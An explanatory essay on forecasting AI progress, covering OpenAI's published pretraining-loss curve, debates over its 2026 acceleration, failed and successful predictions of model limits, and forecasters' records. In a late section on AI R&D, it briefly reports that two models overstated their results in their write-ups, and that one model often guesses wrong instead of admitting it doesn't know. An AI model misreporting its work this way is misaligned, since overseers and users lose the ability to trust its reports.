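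The same gap exists among open models. In Ivanov's sample of 19 reasoning models, from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, a model released a year later scored on average 6.9 ECI points higher at equal loss. Because the sample has only reasoning models, this estimate covers the gradual improvement of post-training but not the initial jump from ordinary chatbots to reasoning models.

### OpenAI's curve

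On November 22, 2026, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, broke with the usual secrecy and published the losses of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. The test text was a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, held out of training. The company had already relied on such data when it built GPT-4.5. As Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* explains, models trained on much of the internet have often seen public test questions or close variants, so a better score may reflect better memory. Private code mostly avoids this problem.

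Pachocki also matched levels of loss with abilities. The table lists these matches as reported by 杨 (2026) in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, and adds the typical probability of the right token that each loss implies.

| Loss | Typical probability of the right token | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Effective step-by-step reasoning, which led to the o-series models |
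| Below 0.80 | At least 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and advanced maths |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Solving long-open maths problems in quick succession |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Expected: new abilities that nobody yet has tests for |

Staff at OpenAI saw the development in the fourth row of the table unfold in their office chat, as a model kept answering questions that researchers had thought about for years. Measured in tokens, the improvement since GPT-4 was from 40 to 47 percent, and nobody could tell from those figures that a model would solve open problems in mathematics.

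*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for decades, as saying that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which points on this scale. That is a little unfair to forecasters, since nobody outside OpenAI could have stated a prediction in units of loss on OpenAI's private code. People did make predictions about AI and open problems, but by date. Yudkowsky's point still holds, because Pachocki filled in the first four rows after the abilities had appeared, and the fifth names no ability. That fifth row would be very hard to prove wrong, and it gives little help to anyone who wants to know whether AI will be able to do a particular task.

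Each row describes what OpenAI got from a base model at that loss with the post-training it had at the time, and a later team might get more from the same base. So the rows aren't loss thresholds like those researchers have found by following small models through pretraining. GPT-4, GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all belong near the second row, although o3 could do many things that GPT-4 could not.

### Seven times faster

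In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and a colleague at METR (2026) fitted two joined straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's 13 published models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022, then by 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026, seven times as fast. They left an unreleased OpenAI model out of the fit, though it appears on the chart. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of between four and ten times.

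Getting from 0.76 to 0.69, the middle of Pachocki's next window, would take more than three years at the old rate and between five and six months at the new one. The shorter estimate assumes that the new line stays straight, and it is based on only a few models from a single year.

Raschka reads the curve as proof that pretraining isn't plateauing, and would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute. That would be more informative, because a kink in loss over calendar time doesn't show that any scaling law has broken. OpenAI might have followed one law throughout, increasing its training compute slowly at first and then quickly. Better algorithms and data could also have lowered the loss reached with a given amount of compute.

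How far OpenAI moved along such a law depends on the floor, which Pachocki concedes nobody knows for this kind of text. Suppose the gap above the floor shrinks by a third for every tenfold increase in effective compute (which counts better methods as extra compute), as on the corrected Chinchilla curve. Reducing the loss from 0.90 to 0.76 then takes about 11 times as much effective compute if the floor is 0.50, and nearly 100 times as much if it is 0.65. Close to the floor, even a small reduction takes a large increase in effective compute, which is one reason a straight line through the losses is hard to interpret.

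### Was OpenAI catching up?

The simplest explanation for the kink is that several years of progress arrived together. gw (2026) argues for this explanation in *gw's Shortform* and criticizes METR for leaving it out. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as the combined result of two years of research. By most outside accounts, OpenAI had spent the previous two years failing to scale up pretraining. Once it solved those problems, it could apply the research it had accumulated and use computing capacity that had kept growing in the meantime. GPT-6.2 came five or six months after Spud, which left time for another large run, since outsiders usually estimate that those take three to four months. gw doesn't insist that this is what happened, but says other explanations should have to improve on it.

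The published losses fit this account well. According to Mowshowitz, they differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart, and start improving again with GPT-5.3. Before the flat stretch, the loss had fallen quickly, by 0.08 in the year or so between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. At that pace, it would have reached 0.76 in early 2025, well over a year before it did. Two points are weak evidence of a trend, but they suggest that 2023 to 2025 was the unusual period, and that the decline of 2026 looks extraordinary partly because METR's fit compares it with a stall.

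Two years of ordinary research progress, applied all at once, might also be enough to reach either of the effective-compute figures above, even without new hardware. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed for a given capability several times over each year, possibly by ten times or more, though the estimates could be off by close to a factor of ten. Over two years, a threefold annual reduction would amount to a factor of 9, and a tenfold one to a factor of 100.

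AI systems may now be speeding up the research itself. Pachocki writes that they have begun to contribute ideas for pretraining algorithms, and that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as early as 2027. The best evidence that such help already matters is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, growth in compute did not explain the speedup, and METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

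The estimate of "twice" ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Readers can't fully check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running collection of comments begun in 2024, the writer nostalgebraist offers a less exciting explanation of the same doubling. In 2024 the ECI trend broke upwards for OpenAI's models but not for Anthropic's. Anthropic's break came in late 2025 and looks much the same, with the slope doubling once between two fairly straight lines. Nobody credited AI coding agents with the first break, because the agents weren't good enough yet. So perhaps the second break also came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which reached Anthropic a year later.

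Anthropic had already released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so this explanation works only if the delay was in training such models at large scale. The two accounts predict different things. If AI help is driving progress and keeps getting better, Anthropic's slope should keep rising and OpenAI should show a second break. Neither should happen if each company gets one doubling from one new method. METR may well have seen something decisive in the redacted material, but the public evidence doesn't rule out nostalgebraist's explanation.

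### Could the kink be an artefact?

OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz passes on a concern that the published losses may not correct for this. The new vocabulary is about twice as large, so the tokenizer tends to split the same text into fewer tokens, each carrying more information. For example, if a file takes 1,000 tokens at an average loss of 0.90, its total loss is 900. If the new tokenizer needs 950 tokens and the model predicts the file as well as before, the average rises to about 0.95. An improvement in 2024 just large enough to offset that rise would have left the chart flat.

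An uncorrected tokenizer change could make progress in the earlier years look slower than it was. It couldn't produce the steep fall of 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again, with the opposite effect.

The philosopher Toby Ord has raised two further doubts. The first is that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible, since OpenAI admits that the held-out sample is small. The second is that recent models train on more code, so their loss on code may have fallen faster than their loss on everything else. Ivanov's work on open models provides some evidence about the second doubt. He calculated losses separately on code, web text and a miscellaneous mixture, all written after the models' training data ended. The three sets of losses correlated strongly, and his main estimate hardly depended on which he used. That makes the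 emphasis on code less worrying, although he did not test OpenAI's models or look for a kink.

Anthropic's curve is a better check because it comes from another company with its own test data. According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was rather flat. The two curves can be compared by shape, though not by height. A sharp bend after a stall at OpenAI and a mild one after steady progress at Anthropic are roughly what one would expect if OpenAI had been catching up. That would not explain the mild acceleration at Anthropic, but AI assistance might.

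Compute alone is unlikely to explain the breaks in the trend. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, and often far less. Meta's largest Llama 3 model used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024, so these frontier models used less than three times as much. Predictions based on how much compute companies can afford will miss this kind of progress.

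### Why the capability indices show no matching break

Neither the ECI nor METR's own index, the MCI, has a break in early 2026 to match the one in OpenAI's loss. If base models had suddenly begun to improve seven times faster, one would expect test scores to speed up too.

Techkoll describes an explanation that Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich of METR proposed in a research note of December 5. Models differ in how well they predict the next token and in how much they gain from writing many tokens before they answer. Models can write at length on both indices, so either kind of progress can raise their scores. The balance between the two has varied over time in OpenAI's models. Suppose better use of tokens adds 12 points to the index one year and 5 the next, while better base models add 2 and then 9. The index would rise by 14 points both years, so it would not show the sharp bend in the loss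 curve.

The note presents this as a hypothesis, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports. The hypothesis explains why the loss was flat when scores rose quickly in 2024 and 2025. It explains 2026 less well, because it requires one source of progress to slow down just as the other speeds up. The two may be linked, since a company has limited researchers and chips, and those it moves to pretraining are no longer available for reinforcement learning. Alternatively, the index may hide a change, because its units come from a fitted formula and a steady rise in points is not necessarily a steady rise in ability.

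Pachocki suggested that companies agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross one until their methods for understanding and monitoring AI reach a stated milestone. Such limits depend on how well those measurements forecast capability. In his reply, Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but he sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports his example that a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable.

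Ivanov adds that a developer could make the measured loss worse without making the model any weaker. His extreme example is a model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss on ordinary text is infinite because it assigns zero probability to tokens that occur there, but it could still be arbitrarily capable. If his results for open models also held for the leading companies' models, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

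Loss and ability sometimes improve together, as seems to have happened in Anthropic's latest work. Its loss curve ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. According to 机器之心, the November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and also scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. So a forecast based on loss can get the direction right for a company that improves its base models, and still miss most of a jump like the one from GPT-4o to o3. Predicting that jump would have required a second curve, for reinforcement learning, and before mid-2023 not even OpenAI had results good enough to draw one with any confidence.

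## Predicted limits compared with what happened

Before 2023, nobody could have plotted how reinforcement learning would improve language models, but people still had to judge what the models would be able to do. Many based their predictions on what the models were getting wrong. Some of these predictions were specific enough to check, and in most cases we can tell what overcame the failure. The cause matters because some predictions were only about pretraining.

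### Comparing words and adding numbers

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes GPT-3's inability to read text in both directions as "a possible explanation" for its failure on Word in Context and its weak results on other tasks, including some that involve comparing two pieces of text. Later accounts make this link sound more certain than the paper does.

For almost two years, further scaling seemed to support this idea. The model in *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) has three times as many parameters as GPT-3. With one solved example in the prompt, it scored 51.3 percent on Word in Context, where guessing scores 50 percent and GPT-3 had scored 48.6. With several examples it scored 58.5 percent, compared with GPT-3's 55.3. A model trained specifically for the task scored 77.9. In January 2022, a reader could reasonably have thought that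 more scale would not help on this task. A few months later PaLM beat chance with one example, and Wei and colleagues attribute this to scale, since PaLM's architecture did not include the proposed change.

The developers may have been partly right. The specialised model came from the T5 family, which reads its input in both directions. PaLM showed that scale was enough to beat chance, but the architecture may still have made a difference.

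Also in 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text can't learn what the text means, because meaning connects words to the world and to what speakers intend. In their main thought experiment, described in the essay *To Dissect an Octopus*, a very intelligent octopus taps an undersea cable and learns to imitate one of two people exchanging messages. Then a bear chases the other person, who asks how to defend herself with some sticks. Bender and Koller thought the octopus would fail here because it had no experience of anything but text. They gave GPT-2 the bear problem and some simple arithmetic, and it failed at both. They wrote that the arithmetic was beyond GPT-2 and, "we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.

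The claim about arithmetic was outdated almost immediately. GPT-3, which had about a hundred times more parameters and data than GPT-2, got every two-digit addition right when its prompt contained solved examples. Its developers searched the training data for 2,000 three-digit additions from their test and found only 17, so memorisation explains little of its success. The blogger Gwern Branwen tried several of Bender and Koller's prompts on GPT-3, which got the arithmetic right and, after some work on the prompt, gave reasonable advice about the bear. Most of the improvement came from scale, and some came from better prompts.

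*To Dissect an Octopus* points out that GPT-2 had learned to continue web pages plausibly, and a plausible continuation of a sum needn't be correct, so its wrong answers were weak evidence about what it had learned. The essay also defends Bender and Koller, who meant the bear example as an illustration. Their main claim was only that some sufficiently sensitive test would expose a system trained on text alone. Their claim about arithmetic was specific enough to check and was wrong, but no number of passed tests can refute the main claim, which also doesn't help predict which tasks a model will fail.

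### Multiplication and the Tower of Hanoi

Language models kept failing at harder arithmetic for longer. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers only 59 percent of the time. Its accuracy fell to near zero on larger problems, up to five digits by five.

A constant error rate can't easily explain such a steep fall. Multiplying two three-digit numbers by hand takes nine single-digit products. If errors are independent and happen only in those products, getting 59 percent of the three-digit problems right means getting each product right about 94 percent of the time. At that rate, GPT-4 would still get 23 percent of the five-digit problems right. Dziri and colleagues propose that the models match parts of a problem to similar parts of their training examples instead of following a general procedure.

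They also found that models often got some digits right by a shortcut. For example, the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. Scores that give partial credit can therefore be misleading, because they can rise smoothly as a model learns shortcuts that may bring it no closer to multiplying.

To see whether training could fix the problem, the researchers finetuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It then multiplied numbers of the sizes it had trained on almost perfectly but failed on larger ones, even when its training examples spelled out every step. They also kept training for 420,000 steps, which cost $50,000, but saw no grokking.

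Dziri and colleagues concluded that transformers could be inherently limited on such tasks, partly because early errors spread, and that writing out the steps doesn't solve the problem. Later results count against the second claim. In the running-total experiments of Sinha and colleagues, written reasoning let a model add up a hundred or more numbers instead of a handful. Some of the small transformers that Zhao and colleagues trained also learned to add numbers longer than any in their training data. Both results concern addition, which is easier than multiplication, but they show that written reasoning can keep errors rare over many steps and that a transformer can learn a procedure that works on longer inputs. A model that can run code avoids the problem, since one line of Python multiplies numbers of any length.

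A similar dispute arose over reasoning models in 2025. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested them on four puzzles that can be made steadily larger. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one, which takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. Reasoning models beat ordinary ones on puzzles of medium difficulty, but above a certain size both kinds scored zero. Near that size the reasoning models also began to reason for less time, although they were far below their limit of 64,000 tokens. Giving them the algorithm didn't help. The paper concluded that the models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities" for planning.

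Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the design of the experiment. The river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of people had no solution because the boat was too small, yet the models lost credit for not solving them. Lawsen also argued that the largest Hanoi puzzles needed more output than the models could produce. The table uses Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move. The last column shows how often a model would succeed if it got each move right 99.73 percent of the time.

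| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed | Success at 99.73% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 50% |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 25% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 6% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 0.002% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | Practically 0% |

The output limit can't be the main explanation. Lawsen concedes that most models failed before nine disks, when the moves would still have fitted easily within the limit. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the Hanoi test with a limit of 30,000 tokens, and no answer reached it. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) let a model solve the puzzle in stages, or through a dialogue between agents, but the model still failed beyond a certain difficulty.

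Compounding errors explain more. In the last column, success falls from 50 percent to almost nothing when the puzzle grows by four disks, though the model is equally reliable at every move. Compounding errors don't explain why the models reasoned less on harder puzzles. Lawsen suggests that the models tend to cut long answers short, and cites an output in which a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long.

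Lawsen then asked several models for a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 nearly always got it right, in under 5,000 tokens, though there were too few trials to give a precise success rate. Because the program is a standard textbook exercise, the result shows that the models knew the algorithm, not that they could have invented it. Shojaee and colleagues had found a real weakness in carrying out a long procedure step by step, but the models could get around it by writing a program instead.

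### ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI tests use unfamiliar puzzles, so a memorised algorithm is of little use. François Chollet created the first version in 2019 and argued that scaling up language models would not solve it. ARC Prize, which runs the tests, reported in December 2024 that GPT-4o scored about 5 percent, while an early version of o3 scored 75.7 percent. Chollet's prediction about scale had held up for five years, and the gain came from reinforcement learning for reasoning. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model now scores 98.5 percent on the first version and 95.0 percent on the second.

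ARC-AGI-3, the latest version, consists of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores with two different harnesses, which are programs that connect a model to a test. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and condenses the conversation when it gets long.

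| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At low effort, switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter raised Astra's score by 80 points without changing the model. Someone who tested Astra only with the Standard harness could have concluded that it was poor at learning new games. Which score is fairer depends on the question. ARC Prize thinks a future general AI should be able to succeed with the Standard harness, which also treats all companies' models alike. The Provider Adapter is closer to how people would use the model in practice.

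OpenAI lists a score of 7.8 percent for its previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The jump to Astra's 99.9 percent looks like one of the largest between two successive models on any test, but OpenAI ran Astra with a harness that changes two settings. Unless Sol had the same settings, part of the jump comes from the change in settings.

ARC Prize had predicted that even an AI that could solve these games would need many more actions than a person, because it would have to explore more. But Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize now says that once a leading model has worked out the rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as people. ARC Prize doesn't consider Astra a general AI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of the real world lacks.

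### Research mathematics

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, and Tier 4 contains the hardest. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), the best score was about 5 percent when Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent. Epoch AI revised the problems in between, so the scores aren't exactly comparable, but a revision can't account for so large a difference. GPT-5.6 Sol had already reached 83.0 percent, so most of the rise came before Astra.

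Even optimists expected progress on FrontierMath to be slower. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that in August 2025 he predicted AI would score 32 percent on the benchmark as a whole by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. AI reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. The cause is harder to identify, because OpenAI credits years of work on both pretraining and reinforcement learning and has published no experiment that separates their effects.

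The cases compare as follows:

| Failure | What overcame it | Time from claim or test to success |
|---|---|---|
| Word in Context | Scale | Two years |
| Simple sums | Scale and better prompts | None: GPT-3 could already do them |
| Long calculations | Reinforcement learning and written reasoning, or running code | Two years |
| Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks | Writing a program | Days |
| First version of ARC-AGI | Reinforcement learning for reasoning | Five years |
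| ARC-AGI-3 | A stronger model and a better harness | One model generation |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Pretraining and reinforcement learning, in unknown shares | 14 months |

Scale alone, or nearly alone, overcame only the first two failures in the table. The others support a broader but vaguer lesson, that developers keep finding ways around known weaknesses.

### Why failed predictions are easier to remember

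These cases can't show how often predicted limits fail, because writers mention failed predictions more often than ones that held up. Suppose experts predict 100 limits and AI systems pass 30 of them within three years. If writers later mention half of those 30 but only one in twenty of the other 70, they will mention 15 failed predictions and three or four that have held up. A reader would think that about four in five such predictions fail, when the true figure is 30 percent.

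Claims that AI will never do something add to the imbalance, because one success can refute them but no amount of continued failure can confirm them. Few people write articles about the claims that remain open.

Some predictions of limits have held up well but attracted little attention. GPT-3's developers wrote that scaling up pure prediction was "likely to hit limits" and would probably need to be combined with another method, such as learning goals from people, reinforcement learning or adding images. Scaling pretraining kept bringing gains, but o3's improvement over GPT-4o at almost the same pretraining loss shows how much reinforcement learning came to matter. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters also correctly expected no large effects on employment or GDP by now.

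To estimate how often predicted limits are overcome, we need lists made before the results were known. The flat tasks in BIG-Bench are one such list, and PaLM rose above chance on 42 of 87. Another is a 2016 survey that asked AI experts when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares their answers with what had happened by the time ChatGPT became popular. It rates the experts as a group "just right", though it notes that dating many of the milestones is subjective. The press's surprise at ChatGPT was therefore a poor guide to how well experts had predicted the field as a whole.

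### Forecasts with numbers

Numerical forecasts are easier to score than claims about limits, and the best-known early ones were far too low. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt organised a contest to predict the best scores on several benchmarks, including MATH, a set of high-school competition problems on which the record was 6.9 percent. His *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) reports that the forecasters expected 12.7 percent by the end of June 2022. The record reached 50.3 percent by then, close to the 52 percent they had expected for 2025.

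That score came from Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google had trained further on scientific and mathematical text. Minerva wrote out its reasoning, and Google took the most common answer from many attempts. Google published the result in the last days of June. Until then the published record was 6.9 percent, so if the contest had closed a week earlier, the same forecast would have looked slightly too optimistic. When progress comes in jumps like this, the result at a single deadline is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill.

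The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines 38 settled questions from a tournament on existential risk. Forecasters had underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks and on QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record at predicting world events such as elections and wars, underestimated AI progress the most, so that record evidently didn't carry over to AI.

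Forecasters did better in a survey about 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was about right for two benchmarks, fairly close for two and much too low for one:

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |

On the other two benchmarks, the forecast was about right for RE-Bench and close for SWE-Bench Verified. The forecasters' task was much easier because o3 had already raised the FrontierMath score from 2 to 24 percent, so they knew the sudden rise had begun.

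Todd compared a wider range of forecasts with what happened in the 18 months up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but they had passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected METR's 80 percent time horizon to reach three hours by the end of the year, but it reached that in April.

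The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve an important open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of those problems. Todd had given this a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, did predict such progress in July 2025, but the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

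Todd blames his errors mainly on two things. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a benchmark as small. Near the bottom of an S-shaped curve, going from 2 to 4 percent is about as much progress as going from 10 to 20, so he should have expected much higher scores to follow.

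Todd had publicly argued that powerful AI might come by 2030, and he chose which forecasts to highlight. But many of the questions came from a panel that had recorded its answers in advance, which limits how much he could have biased the comparison. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel's experts and superforecasters both expect AI to have a larger impact than they had expected nine months earlier.

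Forecasters who work on AI measurement can also predict too low. On January 14, 2026, Cotra predicted that the best 50 percent time horizon on METR's software tasks would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and she gave an 80 percent chance that it would stay below about 40 hours. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, but she went higher in case the recent acceleration was real. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours, and in March she raised her forecast to over 100 hours.

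Cotra's new forecast of 100 hours in December implied about three doublings from February's 12 hours, or one every three and a half months. That rate falls between those METR had measured since 2023 and since 2024, so the forecast was less extreme than it sounds. It is also almost impossible to score. Cotra doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to measure such a horizon, and METR later called its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

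### Forecasts that were too optimistic

Optimists have failed too, often by attaching an early date to a large change. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 of the most prominent public predictions about AI. By August it had settled five and graded four of them as misses:

- AI would make radiologists obsolete. Geoffrey Hinton had said that hospitals should stop training them, and his deadline passed in 2021.
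- AI would write 90 percent of code by the end of 2025 (Dario Amodei).
- AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 (Elon Musk).
- AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 (Sam Altman).

The one correct prediction was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think did so in 2025, scoring 35 points out of 42.

Five predictions are too few for a reliable success rate, and a site that looks for the most attention-grabbing claims will find unusually bold ones. But the pattern fits the gap between benchmark horizons and real work. The one successful forecast was about a contest with clear rules and fixed answers, while three of the four failed ones were about jobs, where tasks are messy and employers have to decide to use AI.

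Todd is less critical of the company leaders, the only group he found to be mostly too optimistic. Assuming that what they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have produced good forecasts. That doesn't justify the original dates, especially as the leaders were promoting their own products, but predicting something a year too early is a smaller error than predicting it nearly three decades too late. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may also turn out too high.

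Todd reports that events have moved at 70 to 90 percent of the speed described in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

### What the strongest models still do badly

Progress on one test often comes with very little progress on another. These are OpenAI's results for two successive leading models:

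| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 7.8% | 99.9% |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| AutomationBench (professional work) | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| GeneBench Pro (science) | 32.3% | 37.1% |
| MedChemBench (science) | 47.4% | 49.3% |
| LifeSciBench (science) | 59.9% | 60.3% |

A model that had become far better at unfamiliar games gained less than 5 points on three of the science tests. The scores alone don't show whether this is a temporary plateau like the ones before earlier jumps, or whether the tests require knowledge and judgment that developers haven't yet found a good way to train.

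Confident guessing is an older weakness. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know. The firm reports in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort, guessed on 59 percent of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. At that rate, a model that answered 600 out of 1,000 questions correctly would give 236 wrong answers and decline to answer the other 164.

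But other models do much better. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), Artificial Analysis gives a rate of 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. In the same example, a 4 percent rate would mean 16 wrong answers. All of these are large language models, so Astra's guessing is not a limit of the technology. It is still a serious problem for Astra's users, and the models that do best on other tests don't necessarily have the lowest rates.

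Paid work also remains difficult. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects to a standard that evaluators consider at least as good as a professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2, and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The best score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, but the best model still fell short on nearly three projects out of five.

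The results are weakest where an AI has to come up with a good new idea. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

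## Which predictions of limits a sudden gain can undermine

Epoch AI's models failed to invent a good training method, and someone might predict from this that language models never will. That prediction could rest on poor scores across several generations of models, a proof that the task is beyond them, a worldwide shortage of computing power or data, or the claim that models lack something the task requires, such as understanding or a body. Sudden gains on other tasks weaken a prediction based on past scores. They do much less to weaken predictions based on a proof or a shortage of resources, which usually fail for other reasons.

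### How much a flat curve should count

In the earlier toy calculation, an analyst gives a 50 percent chance that AI never succeeds and a 50 percent chance that it succeeds within the next six tenfold increases in compute, here from 10²² to 10²⁸ FLOP. The analyst spreads the second 50 percent equally, so each tenfold range has an 8.3 percent chance of containing the threshold for success.

Models then fail at every scale up to 10²⁴ FLOP, which rules out two of the six ranges. "Never" keeps its 50 points and the threshold hypothesis keeps 33.3, so

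P(never) = 50 / (50 + 33.3) = 60%

The chance that the next tenfold increase brings success is 8.3 / 83.3, or 10 percent. If models go on failing up to 10²⁷ FLOP, only one range is left and "never" rises to about 86 percent. The results for analysts who start from other beliefs are:

| Initial probability of "never" | "Never" after failure up to 10²⁴ | Success in the next tenfold | "Never" after failure up to 10²⁷ | Success in the next tenfold |
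|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 21% | 40% | 60% |
| 50% | 60% | 10% | 86% | 14% |
| 90% | 93% | 2% | 98% | 2% |

The optimist in the top row grows more confident about the next step with each failure. The optimist was sure that any threshold lay below 10²⁸ FLOP, so after each failure the remaining probability is divided among fewer ranges. An analyst who started with "never" at 50 percent but spread the other 50 percent over twelve ranges, up to 10³⁴, would put "never" at only 63 percent after failure up to 10²⁷, and the chance that the next tenfold increase reaches the threshold at 5 percent.

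A better measurement can be more informative than testing several larger models. Suppose exact-match accuracy is still zero at 10²⁴ FLOP, and an analyst who puts the probability that the models will never succeed at 60 percent checks whether the log-probability of the correct answers has been rising with scale. Suppose also, using invented figures, that it would be rising in 80 percent of cases where the models eventually succeed and in 20 percent of cases where they never do. If it is rising, the analyst's probability of "never" falls to 27 percent. If it isn't, that probability rises to 86 percent, about the same as after three more tenfold increases in compute without success.

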